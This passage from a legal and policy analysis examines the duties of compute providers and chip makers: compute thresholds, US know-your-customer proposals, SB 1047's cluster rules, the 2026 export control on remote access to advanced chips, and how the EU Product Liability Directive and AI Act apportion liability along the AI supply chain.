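A customer can also skip most of the training by downloading and adapting a model that someone else has published. The customer's bill would then show only the computing used for the adaptation, which may be a tiny fraction of what the original training took.

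Many models give better answers when they use more computing power on each question. Training thresholds don't count this computing, and Egan and Heim explicitly left it out of their proposal. A smaller model running on many chips could be more dangerous than a larger one running on few. The provider would see how many chips the customer was using, but a rule about training would give it no reason to ask about them.

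A compute threshold is useful for deciding which customers to question first, since a customer using 10^26 operations is almost certainly doing something important. It is much less useful for showing that customers below it are safe.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The US government came closest to adopting a know-your-customer (KYC) rule in January 2024, when it proposed one based on two executive orders by different presidents.

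Donald Trump signed the first executive order on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names, attacked American targets from them, and moved to new servers before investigators arrived. The order told the Commerce Department to make providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out processors, storage and networks for customers to run themselves, verify the identity of their foreign customers. Joe Biden signed the second order in October 2023. It also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models, and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

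The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a rule combining them. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, took comments until 29 April 2024.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. It would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and use them to determine which customers were foreign. It would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, by methods it chose, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. The programme would also have had to set out when the provider would refuse or close the account of a customer it could not verify. Providers with a good programme for deterring abuse could have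 applied for an exemption.

Unlike Egan and Heim's, these checks applied no matter how little computing power a customer rented. A French school renting one small server for its website would have had to prove its identity, even for a free trial. The checks covered only foreign customers, so an American developer training the world's largest model would have been exempt, although Biden's order separately required it to report the training run.

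The reports on AI training were narrower. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered:

- who the customer and its beneficial owners were, and how they paid
- the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip
- how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and any serious security breach in the previous four years

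The provider would have had to report what it knew, and Commerce defined knowledge to include being aware that something was very likely true and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by ignoring the obvious. This is stricter than the aiding-and-abetting rulings, under which a supplier is often safer if it asks no questions.

One of the rule's examples concerns a strategic investor, an American company that buys shares in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model of the relevant kind. This requirement would not have covered Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, because Anthropic is American.

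Commerce could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for foreign people, or whole countries, with a record of using American servers for cyberattacks. GovAI points out that Commerce could not have used this power to stop a customer with a clean record from training a model that might be dangerous later.

### Objections to the rule, and what became of it

The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, though most of those resellers probably do not resell cloud services.

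Even the high figure may be too low for the biggest providers. Commerce assumed that checking each new foreign account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, and that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year. That range seems too low for a company like Amazon, which sells cloud services worldwide. At $39 each, a provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million on checks unless it could automate them.

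In the high estimate, running and updating the identity programmes would cost $144 million, while handling all the reports on AI training and from foreign resellers would cost only $15 million. A rule limited to very large customers, as Egan and Heim proposed, would have avoided most of the expense.

When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, some companies and other groups worried that the rules might conflict with European and Californian privacy law. Others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States, or doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get round them. Commerce made some concessions, such as dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers.

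The privacy objection is much stronger against the general identity checks than against the reports on AI training. Checking every foreign customer requires providers to hold personal details about many people who have done nothing wrong. The customers that train very large models are nearly all companies, and privacy law mainly protects individuals.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still require the identity checks, but the department is not known to have issued a final rule. Since 19 November 2026, a separate US export control has addressed part of the same problem by requiring licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

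### California's duties on computing clusters

California tried to cover domestic customers as well. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was mostly about developers, but it also set duties for operators of large computing clusters. These duties applied whenever a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

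The operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what its business purpose was, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator had to check again each time the customer came back for the same amount of computing. It had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run a model. An analysis for the California Assembly described this as part of the bill's "know your customer" requirements.

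Every cloud provider can already close an account, so the shutdown duty would have required little new technology. Stopping one model while leaving the customer's other work running is harder, because the provider usually cannot see which model is on which machine. The bill also required providers to be able to shut customers down but did not say when they must do so. A provider that saw alarming news about a customer would have had to decide for itself, risking legal action from the customer if it acted and possible harm to others if it did not. The bill required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, and cloud providers would have had good reason to do the same.

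The definitions left a considerable gap. A "computing cluster" had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 989 trillion per chip, that is about 101,000 H100s, three times as many as a developer needs to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Counting the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic would lower the number. If the threshold is 101,000 chips, a company with 50,000 H100s could have rented them all to one customer to train a covered model without having any of these duties.

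The cost test could also have excluded some large models as computing prices fell. Training a model with exactly 10^26 operations on 32,500 chips for 90 days takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the cost exceeds $100 million only if the price per chip-hour is above about $1.42. Below that price, the law would not have covered the model, even though it would have been no safer. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation.

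Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. That criticism also applies to the cluster duties, since they depended on the same definition.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but drops that bill's duties on companies that operate clusters. Its threshold is still 10^26 operations, but it expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers can add up more easily than their cloud providers can. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also puts its duties on developers.

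Regulators have little need for cloud providers to identify OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies are well known and can be asked directly. KYC checks would add more for customers that nobody has heard of, or that lie about what they are training. Such customers may be rare among those able to pay for 32,500 chips, but they will become less rare as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train the same model. The checks would then have to cover many more customers, at greater cost, to find the few that regulators did not already know about.

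## Export controls on selling and renting advanced chips

Most proposals to make compute providers check their customers never became law, but US export controls already require chip makers and some data centres to do so. A supplier can break these rules without anybody being hurt, and it pays any fine to the government, not to a victim.

### What a seller has to know

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Since November 2023, a seller of advanced AI chips has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the buyer is located elsewhere, as BIS repeated in May 2026 guidance described in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).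 For example, a seller needs a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

Export controls also apply to a chip after its first sale. A distributor in Singapore that sends an American chip on to Shanghai is re-exporting it and needs a licence, even though neither the distributor nor the buyer is American.

Several of the controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden buyer or use. The export regulations define knowledge to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more.

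BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags, for exporters. They include:

- a customer who won't say what the product is for
- an order that does not fit the customer's business, such as a bakery buying servers
- a buyer who turns down the installation and maintenance that normally come with the product
- a freight company named as the final destination
- a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run the chips

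A seller can generally believe what the customer tells it unless it sees a red flag. If it does, it must investigate and either find an innocent explanation, ask BIS or refuse the sale. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind", for example by discouraging customers from volunteering information.

The standard for aiding and abetting is more lenient toward suppliers than the export rules are. In *Garcia*, it required actual knowledge, and disregarding obvious red flags would not have been enough. Under the export rules, a supplier that disregards them may well have "knowledge". So a chip maker whose salespeople joked about a suspicious buyer and shipped the order anyway could owe the government a large fine but owe nothing to the people the buyer harmed, at least for aiding and abetting.

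Wilful violations of export controls carry criminal fines of up to $1 million each, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so it would be $600 million for a $300 million order of AI chips. BIS can impose some civil fines without proving that the seller knew anything, but not when the rule itself requires knowledge. It can also bar a company from exporting, which could cost a chip maker far more than a fine. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, and BIS did not have to show that the drives had harmed anyone.

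### Why renting was not exporting

Until November 2026, a Malaysian subsidiary that could not buy an Nvidia chip could usually rent one from a nearby data centre. The chip stayed in the data centre, while the customer sent in data and received results. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that conclusion in 2014.

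The opinion made sense when companies mostly rented servers to run websites. The 2018 export control statute kept the same approach. It gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but renting out computing time is a service. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS control remote access directly, but the Senate is not known to have passed it.

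In May 2025 BIS warned that an American company might need a licence to help train a model if it knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or for the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued that January, would also have controlled the export of some finished models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that, under the rule, a cloud provider could in some cases have aided and abetted a violation, and was supposed to ask whether its customer meant to export the model. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

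### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with renting by controlling the chips in the data centre, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it is going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, wherever abroad the data centre is.

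The duty to get a licence can fall on different companies at different times. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Malaysian operator that has only Malaysian customers, and a year later the operator signs a large Beijing developer. Nvidia needed no licence under this part of the rule, because it did not know of any such use when it sold the chips. The operator needs a licence, because it is changing how the chips are used. An operator that already had customers like this has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon be out of date.

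BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It covers the advanced chips that already needed a licence for China, and the servers that contain them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a larger machine. Many other foreign-made goods are exempt from US controls if they contain only a small share of American parts.

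Under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore stock its own data centre in Singapore without this licence, but the exemption does not let it rent a large cluster there to a Chinese developer.

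### About 760 chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, the limit is around 330 chips.

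This limit is far stricter than the thresholds in California's SB 1047 or President Biden's executive order. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But a cluster of that size is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on less than three times as many chips (2,048), each with the same peak speed as the H100.

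The measure is also easier to apply than a count of operations, because nobody has to guess how busy the chips were. The customer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, because the lower number of bits offsets the higher speed in the TPP calculation.

A customer can still split its work. The rule adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole. That should stop one operator from dividing a cluster between two buildings. It may not stop a developer from renting 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and connecting them itself, because each company would see a customer below the limit.

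### What a data centre has to find out

BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. For a data centre, this means finding out where the customer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is. It also has to ask whether the customer is a reseller, because the rule covers indirect access. For example, BIS wants to catch a Singapore company that rents 5,000 chips and passes them on to a developer in Shenzhen.

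Data centre operators will have the same trouble with shell companies as banks do. They will also have to judge whether a customer's headquarters has really moved, for example when a Chinese start-up's founders reincorporate in Singapore and rent an office there. A careful operator would ask where the directors live, who provided the money and where most of the engineers work, and would keep the answers in case BIS asked later.

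BIS had already imposed a similar duty on buyers in China. Under a licensing policy published in January (Federal Register, 2026), it will consider allowing some advanced chips to be sold there if total shipments of a product to China and Macau do not exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other countries. An independent laboratory must test each shipment, but only to confirm what the chips can do.

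### What the rule leaves out

The new licence requirement does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a US data centre, because those chips are never exported. The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have covered such a customer.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it sees no comparable threat to national security. A large Chinese social media company could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend videos. The same chips can train a language model, and the data centre's operator normally can't see the customer's code. It could watch for changes in power use or network traffic, but a customer that trained its recommender by day and a language model by night might be hard to catch.

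The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps a blacklist of foreign companies called the Entity List. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on some of its lists, but it suspended the extension that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a blacklisted company's subsidiary might not be restricted itself, but a chip seller still needs a licence if the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese.

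### Objections from industry, and the effect in China

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so most of their objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main issues. A cloud company that balances work across many sites may have to separate its Chinese customers from its other customers, which could be expensive and leave some of its chips idle.

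The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about past rentals "contestable". If BIS now decides that some of those rentals were illegal, operators could face penalties for business that the 2009 opinion seemed to allow. That would be unfair to an operator that relied on the opinion in good faith, though less so to one that had helped a customer hide its identity.

It is also unclear whom a company should ask if it is confused by the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

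Nvidia's broader objection to export controls is that they push foreign customers towards Chinese chips and give Chinese chip makers the money to catch up. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. The argument is stronger for sales inside China, where Huawei offers an alternative, than for data centres elsewhere, whose other customers may want Nvidia's chips because their software depends on CUDA.

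Chinese developers seem to have relied on renting chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres entirely. Moonshot may still get licences or find chips elsewhere, and a company threatened by a rule has some reason to exaggerate its effect. But if the estimate is even roughly right, overseas data centres had far more leverage over Chinese AI than any supplier has used over an American developer.

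### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. According to a headline in The Information, Jensen Huang's ties to her made possible more than $7 billion of chip sales to China.

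Whether anybody broke the law depends on what happened to the chips and who owned Megaspeed. If somebody shipped the chips to China without a licence, that was smuggling. If they stayed in Singapore but Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the sale still needed a licence. Johnson calls Megaspeed Chinese, while Stan calls it Singaporean. If it was Singaporean and only rented the chips to Chinese customers, it was probably doing what BIS had allowed since 2009.

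Nvidia's own liability would depend on the knowledge standard. When a fairly new company orders billions of dollars' worth of chips, Nvidia should at least ask questions such as who its customers are and whether its buildings can hold all the chips. If Nvidia asked and got convincing answers, it may have complied even if the answers were false. But if its staff had doubts and stopped asking, BIS could treat that as awareness of a high probability of a violation.

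Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and on 3 December he testified to the Senate. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Lawmakers indicated they would keep investigating.

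Huang's remark about smuggling is a considerable change from May 2025, when he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. That December the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which the smugglers had relabelled with the name of an invented company. Knowing that smuggling happens does not give Nvidia knowledge about any particular order, but its chief executive's statement under oath makes it harder for the company to dismiss the next red flag.

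### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress want to use technology in the chips to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, and another machine cannot answer for the chip without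 its key. A late reply is less informative because the network may just have been slow.

Nvidia has opposed building kill switches or back doors into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check requires neither, but foreign customers may not believe that. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips had security risks of this kind. That December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Honest data centre operators might use it to reassure their suppliers, but smugglers would not install it.

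The Chip Security Act is not known to have become law. As of 3 December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Even a perfect location check would leave compliance with much of the November rule dependent on paperwork, because a customer in Beijing can still use a chip that is where it should be in Malaysia.

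### Whether these rules make AI safer

The remote-access rule is meant to keep foreign rivals from using AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, spying and disinformation. People who work on AI safety worry about most of the same things. But apart from the recommender exemption, the rule selects customers by where they are headquartered, which is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous.

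A data centre in Singapore would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai hospital group training a model that reads X-rays. But an American start-up could rent 30,000 chips in Ohio after releasing an untested model with bad results, and export controls would give its compute provider no reason to ask about testing. None of the developers in the lawsuits over chatbot deaths is Chinese, so a licensing rule like this would not have affected any of them.

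One can reasonably argue that the controls still help. If fewer companies can train the most capable models, governments have fewer to watch, and American developers under less pressure from Chinese rivals could spend longer on testing. But the rule doesn't require them to, and they may use a longer lead to release more models instead. The January policy is also hard to reconcile with this argument, because it offers to license some powerful chips for China without requiring safety tests of the models that buyers train on them.

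BIS could add such a condition to an export licence, much as it already requires laboratory tests of the chips. Supplying a customer in the United States involves no export, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover those customers. By then, compute providers would have some practice tracing the owners of foreign customers, such as a Singapore company with owners in Shenzhen, and could use it to find out who runs a US start-up.

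## The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products, and it counts software and AI systems as products. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction moved that date one day earlier than in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey.

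A 1985 directive still governs older products, but an old product counts as new once it is substantially modified. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can be enough. Unless safety rules set another test, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or creates a new one. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large upgrade in 2027.

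### Liability without fault

Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including how children are likely to behave, and any ability the product has to learn after it is sold. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour hurts someone.

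This standard is hard to apply to a chatbot. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes Andrew Tettenborn, a professor in Swansea, wondering what safety people can expect from a program that learns by itself. People don't expect every answer to be right, but most would expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

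- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

A victim can claim under the directive without having bought or used the product. Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT, would have qualified if her son had killed her in Europe and her estate could prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused her death. His violence would not have reduced the manufacturer's liability, because the directive does not allow a reduction when a third party also contributed to the damage. The directive excludes purely financial loss, so pensioners who lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam have no claim under it. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy. National law may offer a remedy for these harms.

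### When the maker of a part is liable

Three definitions decide how far liability extends along the supply chain.

- A **component** is any item, tangible or intangible, that is "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". Related services count as components.
- A **related service** is a digital service that the product needs in order to perform at least one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.
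- **Manufacturer's control** exists if the manufacturer of the whole product adds the component or agrees to someone else adding it. It also exists for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates.

The maker of a component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component was defective, it made the product defective, and the manufacturer controlled its integration. The victim can collect the full amount from either company, and no contract can take that right away. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions to the component maker. The American component-part doctrine, which Judge Conway applied to Google, can make the supplier of a sound part liable for helping to integrate it badly. The directive has no separate rule of this kind.

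### Four suppliers of one chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Berlin sells a health chatbot to the public. The chatbot uses an American developer's model and runs on rented servers containing another company's chips. A large technology company owns 20% of the start-up. The chatbot tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he has a heart attack. As the chatbot's manufacturer, the start-up is liable if the chatbot was defective.

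**The developer** is the most exposed of the four suppliers because its model is both software and a component of the start-up's chatbot. Under the directive, software counts as a product even when customers reach it only through the cloud, and a software developer counts as a manufacturer. The requirement of control is also met because the start-up chose to build the model into its chatbot.

The developer could argue that the start-up caused the problem, for example by instructing the model never to send users to a doctor. It could also argue that the start-up substantially modified the model. Bertuzzi notes that the developer would then have to prove the modification was outside its control, which is difficult if it still updates the model.

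Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would be hard to use for bad medical advice, since researchers have known for years that chatbots invent facts. Finland excludes the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for nearly all products, according to Reed Smith.

The developer's most interesting argument is that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the directive. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A model differs from a newspaper because it produces its advice by running, rather than printing what a person has written,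 and according to the directive's recitals, software can cause damage by running. The man's lawyers should therefore attack the model's tendency to give dangerous answers, not the one wrong sentence.

If the developer had released its model as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to it. The start-up would still be liable for building a defective model into its chatbot.

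**The compute provider's** position depends first on whether renting out servers counts as a "related service". It seems to, because the chatbot cannot answer anyone without servers. *Product Risks Today*, from the law firm Freshfields, notes that the directive never defines "digital service", and suggests a broad meaning based on the regular transmission of data. *Product liability redefined*, from the law firm Shoosmiths, names cloud services as an example of how far the law reaches. But the directive's own examples, which include a voice assistant and a service that regulates a smart fridge, are narrower and do not include rented computing.

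A compute provider might compare itself to an internet provider, because the recitals exclude internet access from related services on the ground that a manufacturer does not control its customers' internet connections. That reason does not fit the start-up, which chose its cloud company and signed a contract with it.

Even if the servers are a related service, the compute provider is liable only if the servers were "defective". Here they worked as they should. Renting them to a careless customer does not make them defective, however much the provider knew about the customer. The result would be different if a storage fault had corrupted the model or poor security had let an intruder alter it.

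*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article on component suppliers, argues that in addition to the defect, courts should consider each company's expertise, whether it should have foreseen the particular use, and how far it took part in the outcome. Those factors would count against a provider that knowingly built a custom cluster for a reckless developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, including the computing, so that each company answers for failures in its own layer. For a compute provider, that would lead to much the same result as the directive.

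A cloud company faces a greater risk if it sells the model as well as the computing, as Amazon does on Bedrock. If it was the first to place a foreign developer's model on the EU market, it is the "importer" and is strictly liable along with the developer. If the developer had already done so, the cloud company is probably only a distributor. A distributor can normally avoid liability if, within a month of the victim's request, it names its own supplier or a liable company in the EU. Denmark proposes to keep its own, tougher rule, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

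**The chip maker** is also liable only if its product is defective. A chip is a movable object and therefore a product in its own right, so its maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that the start-up never controlled which chips were in the servers. The chip maker is liable if a faulty chip corrupts the model's calculations and the error injures somebody, but not if the chip works. The same test applies to the chip maker's drivers and other software, which are also products.

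**The minority investor** is not liable because it is not an "economic operator". That term covers manufacturers, component makers, providers of related services, importers, authorised representatives, distributors and some warehousing and delivery companies, but not shareholders. An investor could become a manufacturer by putting its name on the chatbot or having the chatbot designed for it. Microsoft is the manufacturer of Copilot for this reason, whether or not it owns shares in OpenAI.

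If the start-up goes bankrupt, the directive does not make its investors pay, but it lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money. The man could still collect everything from the developer if its model was defective. He might instead sue only the start-up, which would then have to recover the money from the developer. Bertuzzi expects that large AI companies could use their licences to make customers give up their right to recover such money.

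### Getting the evidence

A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to organise technical material so people can understand it. This is a considerable change in countries where claimants have had little access to a company's files.

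But the duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. As Freshfields explains, the manufacturer of a product does not have to obtain documents from the provider of a related service. The Berlin start-up may have no records of how the developer tested its model, and national law determines whether a court can order a company outside the lawsuit to produce them. The man therefore has a good reason to sue the developer as well, even if the start-up could pay him in full.

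Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The defendant failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, courts must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

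Another presumption will probably matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the victim only has to show that the defect or link is likely, without explaining how the model works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, told Bertuzzi that the rule on difficult cases is a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will use it. Finland and Sweden have drafted versions with less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

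Under these rules, the compute provider can still argue that its servers worked properly, which is its main defence. A presumption might help a victim prove that a chatbot was defective, but that would not make the servers defective.

### When a cloud host is protected

A cloud company may have a separate defence under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. The Act protects hosting services, which store information for the customers who provide it. A host is not liable for illegal information if it does not know about it. In a claim for damages, it also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once a host knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access to it. Member states cannot impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

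The Act's recitals give cloud computing as an example of hosting. A model that a customer uploads is information, so the protection could cover a claim about storing it. It is less certain that the protection covers running the model, because the chatbot's answers did not exist when the customer uploaded the model, and the cloud company's processors helped to produce them. A court could treat the answers as the customer's information, because the customer's software generated them, or decide that generating them is not storage.

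The protection would make little difference to a claim under the directive. A cloud company whose servers worked does not need it, and a claim over defective servers concerns the company's own service, not the customer's information. The protection also does not help a company that sells a model as its importer.

The protection could matter more in a claim for carelessness under national law. For instance, a cloud company that kept hosting a fraudster's voice-cloning model after the police had named the account would probably lose the protection, because it knew about the fraud. It would not automatically be liable, but it would have to defend itself under the ordinary national rules.

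### What the AI Act asks of suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, with its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Fines under the Act go to public authorities, not victims, but breaking one of its safety rules could lead a court to presume under the directive that the product was defective.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official guide, gives the current text. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its "provider" and takes on all the duties of that role. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that customers must not put its system to high-risk use.

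Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. An amendment in July 2026 extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

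"Services" is broad enough to include rented computing, and *Recital 88* of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions suppliers that help train a model. So a cloud company that hosts a recruitment system may well need such an agreement, perhaps covering security and activity records. But Article 25 places no duty on compute providers as such to identify customers, watch for dangerous training runs or cut off service. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the main actors into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and leaves out compute providers.

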